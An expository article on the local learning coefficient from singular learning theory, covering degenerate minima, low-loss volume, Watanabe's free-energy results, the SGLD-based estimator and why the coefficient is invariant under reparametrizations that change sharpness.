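# The Local Learning Coefficient of a Trained Neural Network

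## Loss, minima and degeneracy in a neural network

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes one trained solution of a neural network. Other weight settings near a good solution do almost as well, and the LLC measures how fast their volume shrinks as the tolerance for "almost" gets tighter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of how complex a trained network is. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Comparing the LLC with older and simpler measures, such as the number of weights or the curvature of the loss, takes some statistical vocabulary and a little calculus.

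### Loss and parameter space

A neural network with a fixed architecture computes a function f(x, w) of an input x, where w is the list of its d weights. These weights are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional parameter space, and training moves that point.

To a statistician the network is also a model, that is, a family of probability distributions p(y | x, w), one for each w. A classifier outputs such probabilities directly. A network that outputs a number becomes a model of this kind once one assumes that the true answers scatter around its output with Gaussian noise of variance one. The training loss on n examples is the average negative log-likelihood:

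L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p over n examples, so it is low when the network gives high probability to the answers that occurred. For a classifier, this is the cross-entropy loss. Under unit-variance Gaussian noise, −log p is the squared error ½(y − f(x, w))² plus a constant. The population loss L(w) replaces the average over n examples with an average over the whole distribution that produced them. The theory concerns the shape of L(w), but L(w) can't be computed exactly for real data, so L_n(w) is used as an estimate.

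Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, splits the population loss into two parts, L(w) = S + K(w). S is the entropy of the data, the part of the loss that no model can remove. K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is never negative and is zero only where the two coincide. Since S does not depend on w, L and K differ only by a constant. If K(w) = 0 for some w, the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and statisticians call that distribution realizable.

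A parameter w* is a local minimum if no nearby parameter has lower population loss. Training uses the empirical loss L_n and stops after finitely many steps, so it ends near a local minimum at best. We assume for now that it ends exactly at one.

### Curvature at a minimum

At a local minimum inside the parameter space the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so the first informative term of the Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

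L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. Its eigenvectors give d perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. At a minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. If all are positive, the loss near w* is shaped like a bowl. If at least one is zero, the minimum is degenerate. The quadratic approximation is then flat along some direction, and any change in the loss along that direction comes from higher-order terms.

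Degenerate minima turn up in the smallest network that has two layers. Take f(x) = abx, with one input, one output and two weights a and b. Suppose that the true rule is y = 6x plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and that the average of x² is 1. Then

K(a, b) = ½ (ab − 6)²

and only the product of the weights matters. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−12, −½) all compute 6x, as does every other point of the hyperbola ab = 6. There is no best parameter here, only a curve of equally good ones. At (2, 3) the Hessian has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), with eigenvalues 13 and 0. The direction with eigenvalue zero is (2, −3), the tangent to the hyperbola: a small step that way raises a and lowers b so that the product hardly changes.

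### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. The (j, k) entry of the Fisher matrix at w is the average of (∂ log p/∂wⱼ)(∂ log p/∂wₖ) over data the model generates at w. The matrix measures how quickly the distribution changes as w moves. If it is not invertible, there is a direction in which the distribution does not change to first order.

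The two conditions are related, but a model can meet one and fail the other. A Gaussian with mean w³ has a different distribution for every w, but its Fisher information, 9w⁴, is zero at w = 0. The network abx fails both conditions. Its Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so the determinant is zero at every point of the plane. On the hyperbola of best parameters, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, as Watanabe notes it must whenever the true distribution is realizable.

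Practical networks are singular for much the same reason. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by some t > 0 multiplies the output by t. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) derives from this symmetry that a feedforward ReLU network has a degenerate Fisher matrix at every nontrivial weight vector. If the truth is realizable, the Hessian is also degenerate at every best parameter. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have further ways to change the weights without changing the function. In an attention head, for example, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, a large-scale version of ab (Bushnaq,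 Mendel and colleagues, 2024, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Other freedoms exist only at some solutions. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can take any values, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Murfet calls the scaling symmetries of ReLU units boring. They are present almost everywhere, and if they were the only source of degeneracy, one could factor them out and go on as before. He finds singular models interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy.

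### Low-loss volume

Consider a small ball around w* in which the loss never falls below L(w*). For a tolerance ε > 0, the low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of the points in the ball with loss below L(w*) + ε. We measure degeneracy by how V(ε) behaves as ε goes to zero.

Start with a regular case in two dimensions, L(w) = w₁² + w₂². The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, and its area is πε. Halving the tolerance halves the area. With d squares in place of two, the region is a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, and its volume is proportional to (√ε)^d, that is, to ε^(d/2). Unequal curvatures do not alter the exponent. If the Hessian has eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, all positive, the region is approximately an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(2ε/hᵢ), and

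V(ε) ≈ C · (det H)^(−1/2) · ε^(d/2)

where C depends only on d. Curvature enters through the determinant, as a constant factor, while the exponent simply counts parameters and divides by two. In the limit the exponent dominates. With two parameters, a tolerance a hundred times tighter leaves a hundredth of the volume; with ten parameters it leaves one part in ten billion, however gently the bowl curves.

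At a degenerate minimum, det H = 0 and the right-hand side is infinite. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, attribute this failure to the second-order expansion, which no longer contains enough information about how the volume changes. For abx, one can measure the region directly from the loss. Near (2, 3), the points with loss below ε satisfy |ab − 6| < √(2ε). They form a strip along the hyperbola, with fixed length inside the ball and thickness of about 2√(2ε/13). The area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), as the d/2 law predicts for a model with one parameter, although this network has two.

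If the true rule is y = 0, the best parameters are those with ab = 0. They form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Levine works out the low-loss area on a square around the crossing for the loss a²b², which equals the network's loss up to a constant factor. The area is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The exponent is still ½, but the crossing adds a logarithmic factor, so there is slightly more low-loss area than any strip of fixed length would have.

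### Why classical statistics charges half a logarithm per parameter

The exponent d/2 is well known in statistics from the comparison of models. A Bayesian starts from a prior density φ(w) over parameters and scores a whole model by its free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gave to the data, so a lower free energy is better. A rough argument connects it to volume. The factor exp(−n L_n(w)) is negligible wherever the loss exceeds its minimum by much more than 1/n. What survives is the height of the integrand at the best-fitting parameter ŵ, multiplied by the volume of parameters within about 1/n of the minimum. In a regular model that volume is proportional to n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is (d/2) log n. Hence

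F_n ≈ n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

The right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Each parameter adds ½ log n to it, which is about 6.9 for a million training examples. An extra parameter is therefore worth having if it lowers the loss, summed over all million examples, by more than 6.9.

The BIC gives absurd results for neural networks. Suppose a classifier has a thousand classes and a million training examples. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of log 1000, or about 6.9, per example, which adds up to 6.9 million. A network with a million weights has a BIC penalty of 6.9 million even if it makes no errors, so by the BIC no larger network could ever beat guessing. Murfet and colleagues attribute the problem to the derivation of the BIC, which approximates the integral by a Gaussian one. That approximation is valid only for regular models.

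Watanabe proved what takes its place. Let w₀ be a parameter of lowest population loss. Then

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

The number λ is the learning coefficient of the model, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Over the entire parameter space, the volume of low-loss parameters scales as ε to the power λ, times a logarithm to the power m − 1. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the BIC. λ is always a positive rational number. If the prior is positive at the best parameters, λ equals what algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and if the truth is also realizable, λ is at most d/2. The theorem requires a compact parameter space, a log-likelihood ratio that is analytic in w (locally equal to a convergent power series), and a technical bound on the variance of that ratio, which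 holds automatically for a realizable truth.

ReLU networks need not satisfy the analyticity condition, because a ReLU has a kink. Murfet and colleagues acknowledge that it is strictly incorrect to speak of an RLCT for these networks. In their experiments, the estimates for small ReLU networks were close to those for a smooth, analytic approximation, which is somewhat reassuring but provides little evidence about large networks.

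Mathematicians have calculated λ by hand for several small models. For one neural network with three parameters, Watanabe obtains λ = 3/4, half of the regular value 3/2. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) lists the same value for a three-parameter mixture of two Gaussians when the data come from a single Gaussian. The "effective number of parameters", 2λ, is 1.5 for both models, so it need not be a whole number. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows that, for networks with polynomial activations and well-behaved target functions, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries. This formula also fits the model abx with target 6x, which has two weights and one scaling symmetry, giving (2 − 1)/2 = ½, the same λ as for the strip.

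### One number for a whole model

The learning coefficient λ is a property of a model and a data distribution together, so it is the same for every network with a given architecture and data source, wherever in parameter space training ended. When there are many best parameters, λ reflects the most degenerate of them, which a particular training run may never have come near. In his interview with AXRP, Murfet describes a loss landscape with several minima. Near the lowest, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares; near a slightly higher one, a sum of nine; and near a third, higher still, a sum of eight. Volume scales at a different rate around each minimum, and a Bayesian with limited data may prefer a higher, more degenerate minimum to the lowest.

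Gradient descent stops at one point in such a landscape, and people deploy and study the weights at that point. The volume argument requires only a small ball around a minimum, so it isn't limited to the lowest minimum or to the parameter space as a whole. What can we say about the degeneracy of the solution that training found?

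## Defining the local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues answer this question by applying Watanabe's volume law to V(ε), the low-loss volume in a small closed ball B around a local minimum w*, instead of to the whole parameter space. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ(w*) · (−log ε)^(m(w*) − 1)

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Here c is a positive constant, λ(w*) is a positive rational number and m(w*) is a positive whole number. λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient, and m(w*) is the local multiplicity. No other pair of numbers fits the same V(ε), because changing either one would send the ratio to zero or infinity.

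When m(w*) = 1, making the tolerance ten times tighter divides the volume by 10^λ(w*). A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. If the Hessian at w* is invertible, the LLC has the regular value d/2, so it can't be used to tell such minima apart. The LLC cannot exceed d/2 at a minimum inside the parameter space, because the loss there rises at most quadratically, so the low-loss region always contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε.

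The idea of assigning such a number to a single point predates the term "local learning coefficient". Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, defines the real log canonical threshold at a point of lowest loss and sketches a local version of the learning theory. Lau and colleagues credit the book for both. They extended the definition to local minima that are not global, proposed it as a complexity measure for trained networks, and built an estimator for it.

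### How the ball affects the exponent

A network with two weights is enough to show what the choice of ball does. It has one input, one hidden unit that squares its input, and one output, so f(x) = b(ax)². This is the simplest case of an example by Graziani. If the true rule is y = 0 plus noise, the loss exceeds its minimum by a multiple of b²a⁴. Writing w₁ for b and w₂ for a, and dropping the constant, gives

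L(w₁, w₂) = w₁² w₂⁴

a function that Lau and colleagues also use to illustrate the definition. The loss is zero on both coordinate axes. On the line w₁ = 0 the output weight is zero and the hidden weight can take any value; on the line w₂ = 0 it is the other way round.

To find the low-loss area around the origin, it is easier to use the square with corners (±1, ±1) than a disc, and the exponent is the same. A point has loss below ε when |w₁| < √ε / w₂². For |w₂| below ε^(1/4) this allows every w₁ in the square, and beyond that the allowed range narrows. Adding up the ranges over all w₂ gives an exact area:

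V(ε) = 8 ε^(1/4) − 4 ε^(1/2)

For small ε the first term dominates, so the LLC at the origin is ¼, with multiplicity 1.

In a disc of radius 0.1 around the point (0, 0.5), w₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so the factor w₂⁴ is never close to zero and the loss rises quadratically with w₁. The low-loss region is a thin strip along the line w₁ = 0 with area close to (5/3) ε^(1/2), so the LLC is ½. A disc of radius 1 around the same point also contains the origin and a piece of the line w₂ = 0, and the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance from that line. The area becomes about 7.4 ε^(1/4), and the exponent falls to ¼. At a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁸, the low-loss area is about 0.00017 in the small disc and about 0.074 in the large one.

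At a radius of exactly 0.5, the edge of the disc touches the origin and the exponent is 3/10. Near the origin, the disc includes only points above its parabola-like edge, so it excludes most of the low-loss area there. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, treats a similar case with the same function. His calculation implies an exponent for the loss of ⅓ on the wedge 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂ and ¼ on the wedge 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ w₁. (Lin states the thresholds for w₁w₂², the square root of the loss, which makes them twice as large.) The threshold at a point on the edge of a region therefore depends on the shape of the edge.

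A larger ball never has a larger exponent, provided w* still has the lowest loss in the larger ball. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so its low-loss volume is at least as great at every ε. If its exponent were larger, that volume would shrink faster as ε decreases and eventually drop below the smaller ball's, which is impossible.

Shrinking the ball can therefore only raise the exponent or leave it unchanged, and Lin proves that the exponent stops changing once the ball is small enough. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on the dynamics of gradient descent, notes that anyone using the definition must choose a radius, and it takes the limit of small radii as the basic case. Below, λ(w*) means the value shared by all sufficiently small balls around w*, which is ½ at (0, 0.5).

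### The same number from a zeta function and from the free energy

*Useful Facts about RLCT* (Lin, 2012) lists three equivalent definitions of the threshold, by volume, by the poles of a zeta function, and by the decay of an integral that Bayesian statisticians use. All three depend on the loss only through the volume at each loss level. Let t be the excess loss, L(w) − L(w*). The volume of points with excess loss between t and t + dt is V′(t) dt, so integrating any function of the loss over the ball reduces to an integral over t.

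The local zeta function is

ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w*))^z dw

with w running over the ball. If V(t) = c t^λ up to some level T, then V′(t) = cλ t^(λ−1) and

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z · cλ t^(λ−1) dt = cλ T^(z+λ) / (z + λ)

The integral converges for z > −λ, but the formula on the right is defined for every z except −λ, where it becomes infinite. Such a point is called a pole. In general, the largest pole of ζ is −λ(w*), and its order, the power of 1/(z + λ) that appears there, is m(w*). Equivalently, the integral of the excess loss to the power −s is finite for s below λ(w*) and infinite above it (*On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics*, 2026).

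For w₁²w₂⁴ on the square, one can integrate over each variable separately:

ζ(z) = 4 / ((2z + 1)(4z + 1)) = 8/(4z + 1) − 4/(2z + 1)

The poles, −¼ and −½, are the negatives of the exponents in the area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The larger pole, −¼, gives an LLC of ¼.

This calculation was easy because the loss is a product of powers. Suppose the excess loss in some coordinates u is u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element contributes a factor |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d). Each coordinate then produces a pole at −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and λ is the smallest (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist, patch by patch, for any analytic function. For example, the bowl w₁² + w₂² is a sum, but the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), with area element |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² never vanishes, so it doesn't affect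 the pole. With k = 1 and h = 1, the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2 for two parameters. Watanabe's book defines the threshold at a point by this formula, taking the minimum over the patches that meet the point. Since the hⱼ and kⱼ are whole numbers, the LLC is always rational.

The free energy gives the third form. Replacing the power t^z by the exponential e^(−nt), and substituting s = nt, gives

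∫ exp(−n(L(w) − L(w*))) dw ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, so that c Γ(λ + 1) is a constant. Minus the logarithm of this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The exponent of the volume has become the coefficient of log n.

A Bayesian with real data has the training loss L_n in place of L. The local free energy is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight of the ball before normalization, and Lau and colleagues derive for it

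−log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

The integral again runs over the ball B, which now serves as a parameter space in its own right, with the prior φ restricted to it and rescaled to total 1. The loss L(w*) replaces the lowest loss of the whole model. Watanabe's free-energy theorem then applies to this small model if the theorem's conditions hold. If the prior is positive at w*, it affects only the bounded term.

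### Local and whole-model coefficients

Minima close to w* with the same loss can have a higher LLC than w* but never a lower one, a property called lower semicontinuity. If w′ is such a minimum, a small ball around it fits inside a ball around w* that is small enough for the exponent to have settled at λ(w*). The ball around w′ has no more low-loss volume than the ball around w*, so its exponent is no smaller. On the line w₁ = 0 in the example, the LLC is ½ at every point except the origin, where it is ¼.

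A similar argument relates the LLC to Watanabe's learning coefficient for the whole model. If the parameter space is compact, a finite number of such balls covers all the global minima. For a minimum on the edge of the space, only the part of the ball inside the space counts. Outside the balls, the loss exceeds its lowest value by at least some fixed amount, so for small ε all the low-loss volume lies inside them. This volume is at least the low-loss volume in any one ball and at most the sum of the low-loss volumes in all of them. As ε shrinks, the balls with the smallest exponent dominate. The model's learning coefficient is therefore the smallest LLC among its global minima, as Lin proves. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, define the model's coefficient as this smallest value. For a standard model of test answers, they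 calculate the local coefficient at every parameter that fits the true distribution exactly and obtain the global one from these.

Local minima above the lowest loss do not affect the whole-model coefficient. In Murfet's landscape with three minima, the LLC is 5 at the lowest minimum (where the loss is locally a sum of ten squares), 4.5 at the next and 4 at the highest. The whole-model coefficient is therefore 5, which matches the LLC of only one of the three solutions that training might reach.

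Global minima can also differ from one another. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, an economics paper, considers a worker who tries to explain a poor career by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The excess loss in Jin's example is

K(q, c) = ½ q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

where d is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (here not the number of parameters). It vanishes if the worker has no ability, q = 0, and also if her ability is real but circumstances cancel it exactly, q = c = d. Both explanations fit perfectly. Along the line q = 0 the loss rises as the square of one variable, so the LLC is ½. Around the isolated point (d, d) it rises as a sum of two squares, and the LLC is 1. At a small tolerance the line keeps a volume of order ε^(1/2) and the point only one of order ε. Jin proves that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on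 the best-fitting parameters with the smallest LLC, so the worker ends up blaming herself.

That theorem concerns a Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent may well stop at a point like (d, d). There, the whole-model coefficient of ½ would understate how fast the volume around the solution shrinks.

### Conditions, and where real networks may fail them

The volume law holds only if w* is a true local minimum of the population loss. If the ball contains points of lower loss, V(ε) tends to their volume instead of zero as ε → 0, and the law gives no exponent. Training ends near a true minimum at best, so a trained network may not meet this condition.

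The law also requires the loss to be analytic, not just smooth. The function exp(−1/w²), with the value 0 at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, but its low-loss volume is 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. A non-constant analytic function can't be this flat. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU units meet the condition, as *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) points out.

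It is unclear how much the kink in a ReLU matters. The ReLU is piecewise analytic, and *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) uses this to show that the training loss of such networks is analytic on a "big enough" set. But the LLC is defined using a whole ball around w*, and minima can lie exactly on a kink. Consider the network b · ReLU(ax) with true rule y = 0. Its excess loss is a²b² times one constant when a is positive and another when a is negative, because different inputs activate the unit in the two cases. Unless the constants are equal, the loss is not analytic at a = 0. The volume law still holds, because one can apply it to each side separately and add the results, which gives an exponent of ½ and a multiplicity of 2. Direct calculation is also possible for some larger networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*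 (2025) extends known results on linear networks to three-layer networks with ReLU units, but no general theorem covers the ReLU networks people train.

The free-energy formula requires more than the volume law, because the training loss is noisy. For an example x, let r(x, w) = log p(x | w*) − log p(x | w) be the amount by which w does worse than w*. Its average over the data is the excess loss K(w) − K(w*). The condition of relatively finite variance says that for some constant c₀ and all w in the ball,

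average of r(x, w)² ≤ c₀ · average of r(x, w)

Over n examples, the total excess loss of w has mean n(K(w) − K(w*)) and variance at most c₀ times that mean. The parameters that determine the free energy are those for which the mean is of order 1. For these the noise is also of order 1, so it contributes only to the bounded term. The condition also implies that all the best parameters in the ball define the same distribution, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes, because if w has the same loss as w*, the average of r is zero, so the average of r² must be zero too.

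A small example shows how the standard expansion of the free energy can fail. Suppose the data are points in the plane, scattered around the origin with Gaussian noise, and the model is a Gaussian with parameters s and θ, whose centre lies at distance 1 + s² from the origin in direction θ. When s = 0, every direction fits the true distribution equally well, so the best parameters form a circle, but they define different distributions. The average of n data points lies about 1/√n from the origin, and the directions on that side fit the sample better. The difference in training loss, multiplied by n, is of order √n, which for large n is far greater than any multiple of log n. The same happens in a small ball around one point of the circle. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) works out the free energy for models like this one and finds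 a term that the standard expansion lacks.

A realizable truth guarantees relatively finite variance, so the condition holds in experiments where one network generates the training data for another. The guarantee does not extend to a local minimum whose loss is above the entropy of the data, even if the model can represent the truth at other parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, assumes a version of the condition at minima that are not global. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

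They also assume, for the free-energy formula, that no minimum in the ball with the same loss as w* is more degenerate than w*. If one is, it dominates the integral, and the coefficient of log n is its LLC, not λ(w*). For example, in the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0.5), the coefficient would be ¼ instead of ½. By the semicontinuity argument above, a small enough ball always satisfies this assumption, but in practice nobody knows how small the ball has to be. At (0, 0.001) the LLC is still ½, but only discs with a radius below 0.001 have that exponent.

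### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) for a large network, and the integral in the local free energy is just as intractable. The estimator that Lau and colleagues propose replaces both with an average of the loss over random parameters near w*:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The average E is over parameters w drawn with a probability density proportional to

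exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

L_n(w*) is the training loss at the solution, and the difference in brackets is how much higher the loss is, on average, at the sampled parameters. The first term in the exponent makes high-loss parameters improbable, so the samples spread out where the loss is flat and stay close to w* where it is steep.

Multiplying this rise in loss by nβ gives the exponent λ. With N = nβ and sampling noise ignored, the free energy calculation shows that the integral of exp(−N(L(w) − L(w*))) is approximately C · N^(−λ). The derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to N is minus the average excess loss, and it is also approximately −λ/N. The average excess loss is therefore approximately λ/N, and multiplying by N gives λ. The same result can be checked one direction at a time. If the loss rises as ½hw² along some direction, the samples have variance 1/(Nh) there,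 and the average rise is 1/(2N) whatever the curvature h, so that direction contributes ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ contributes ¼, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the logarithm in the volume law lowers the result by (m − 1)/log N, which shrinks very slowly as N grows.

The inverse temperature β, a term from statistical physics, sets how strongly high loss reduces the probability of a sample. Any β would work in the noiseless calculation. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, from Watanabe's work on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). The average of nL_n(w) is then approximately nL_n(w*) + λ/β = nL_n(w*) + λ log n, the first two terms of the free energy. For a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,000. The randomness of the training set still leaves an error in λ̂ of order √(λ/(2 log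 n)). For an LLC of 100 and a million examples, that error is about 2, and a larger data set hardly reduces it.

The estimator replaces the ball with a Gaussian pull towards w*, of strength γ, because a hard boundary is awkward for a sampler. In directions where the loss is flat, samples typically stay within about 1/√γ of w*. In practice, w* comes from training on the same data used to compute L_n, which could bias the estimate. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments on networks with known coefficients.

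The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD starts at w* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the parameters slightly down the gradient of the loss, which is estimated on a small random batch of training examples and multiplied by nβ, and slightly back towards w* in proportion to γ. It also adds Gaussian noise, with variance matched to the step size, to keep the parameters from settling in the nearest minimum. After enough steps, the positions visited are approximately draws from the density above, and the average of their batch losses estimates E[L_n(w)]. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Too few steps, or steps that are too small, leave the sampler close to its starting point and make λ̂ too low, while steps that are too large make the sampler unstable. Lau and colleagues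 discard the early part of each run, until the loss has stopped rising.

One step linking the estimator to the definition is unproven. Lau and colleagues show that the average of nL_n(w) agrees, in its leading terms, with the free energy under the Gaussian pull. The free energy of a ball is a different quantity, and its coefficient of log n need not be the same. They conjecture that the two coefficients agree under certain conditions on γ, report that all their experiments support this, and leave the proof and exact conditions to future work.

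The loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows why conditions are needed. At w* = (0, 0.5) the LLC is ½, but the noiseless value of λ̂ for a million examples depends on γ. With γ = 1 it is about 0.24, because the pull toward w* is so weak that the samples reach the more degenerate line w₂ = 0. With γ = 100 it is about 0.48. With γ = 10,000 it is about 0.24 again, because the pull is now stronger than the loss and keeps the samples so close to w* that the loss hardly rises. No fixed γ is reliable as n grows without limit, because the Gaussian always gives the line w₂ = 0 some weight, and however small that weight is, the line eventually determines the coefficient of log n.

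## Reparametrization and the objection to sharpness

Long before the LLC, researchers studied the loss around a solution to explain why some trained networks generalize well, meaning that their loss on unseen examples is close to their loss on the training examples. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that this happens at flat minima, which they defined as large connected regions of weight space where the error is nearly constant. Their argument came from data compression. At a flat minimum, one can round the weights coarsely without raising the error much, so they take few bits to write down, and a short description suggests that the network hasn't memorized the noise in its data.

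Later work mostly measured the opposite property, sharpness. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues measured it by the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the solution. Other researchers used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Networks that generalized well tended to be at flatter minima. But all these measures depend on distances between weight settings, and two settings can be far apart and still compute the same function.

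### The same function at a sharper minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this into an objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They apply the scaling symmetry of ReLU units to a whole layer, multiplying its weights by α > 0 and dividing the next layer's weights by α, and prove that this rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp.

The network abx shows how. If the true rule is y = x, its squared error is, up to a constant factor and the noise,

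L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

Every point (α, 1/α) is a minimum and computes the same function. The Hessian there has rows (2/α², 2) and (2, 2α²), so its determinant is zero and its only non-zero eigenvalue equals the trace:

tr H = 2(α² + 1/α²)

The trace is 4 at α = 1 and about 200 at α = 10. Keskar's sharpness also grows. Within distance 0.1 of (1, 1) the loss rises to at most 0.021, but within the same distance of (10, 0.1) it rises to 1.0, because a step of 0.1 can double the second weight or set it to zero. The general proof uses the same idea. It shrinks a layer until its norm equals the radius of the neighbourhood, which then contains a network with that layer set to zero. That network's output doesn't depend on its input, and its loss is high.

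Rescaling can make many directions sharp at once. For a network with several layers, Dinh and colleagues show that it can push all but n_min of the Hessian's r non-zero eigenvalues above any bound, where n_min is the number of weights in the smallest layer. In a network with ten layers of equal size whose Hessian has half the full rank, this applies to four fifths of the non-zero eigenvalues.

The 1997 definition fails in the opposite way, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. For (ab − 1)², the points with loss below ε form an endless strip along the hyperbola ab = 1. At a given a, the strip's width in the b direction is 2√ε/a, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√ε log A, which grows without limit as A increases. The LLC avoids this by measuring volume only inside a ball.

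Their second argument needs no symmetry. The choice of coordinates for a family of functions is arbitrary, and a change of coordinates can stretch the space around one minimum and compress it around another. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish a symmetry, which relates two points of one parameter space with one loss function, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), from a reparametrization, which relates two descriptions of the same point, with a different formula for the loss in each. Weight normalization, a common reparametrization, replaces a unit's weight vector w by a scale s and a vector v, with w = s v/‖v‖. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a standard Bayesian score, which includes the determinant of the Hessian, for a trained network before and after rewriting it in this form. The loss stayed the same, but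 the score changed from −212.7 to −227.1.

How much the objection matters in practice depends on which minima training reaches. For (ab − 1)², gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends near (1.06, 0.94), where the trace is 4.03, close to its lowest possible value. To end at (10, 0.1), it would have to start with a weight of about 10. Sharpness could therefore still be informative when comparing networks trained in similar ways. Dinh and colleagues rule out flatness as an explanation by itself, since the function at the sharp point generalizes exactly as well as the one at the flat point. In their view, flatness means nothing until one specifies the parametrization.

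### Why the LLC does not change

Let u = g(w) be new coordinates near w*, where both g and its inverse have derivatives of every order, and let L̃(u) = L(w) be the loss in the new coordinates. The Jacobian J(w) is the matrix of first derivatives of g, and |det J(w)| is the factor by which g stretches small volumes at w. If V(ε) is the low-loss volume in a small closed ball around w*, the corresponding volume in the new coordinates is

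Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det J(w)| dw

over the points of the ball with loss below L(w*) + ε. Because g has a smooth inverse, det J(w) is never zero. A continuous function without zeros on a closed ball has an absolute value between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, and so

c₁ V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂ V(ε)

If V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), then Ṽ(ε) lies between two constant multiples of that expression, so it has the same λ and m. Lau and colleagues give this proof, but it needs one addition because g turns the ball into some other shape. That shape contains a small ball around g(w*) and lies inside a larger one, and all sufficiently small balls give the same exponent.

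The proof also applies to Dinh's rescalings. The map from (a, b) to (10a, b/10) is smooth, has a smooth inverse, preserves the loss and takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), so the LLC is the same at both points. It equals ½, as it did for the strip along ab = 6.

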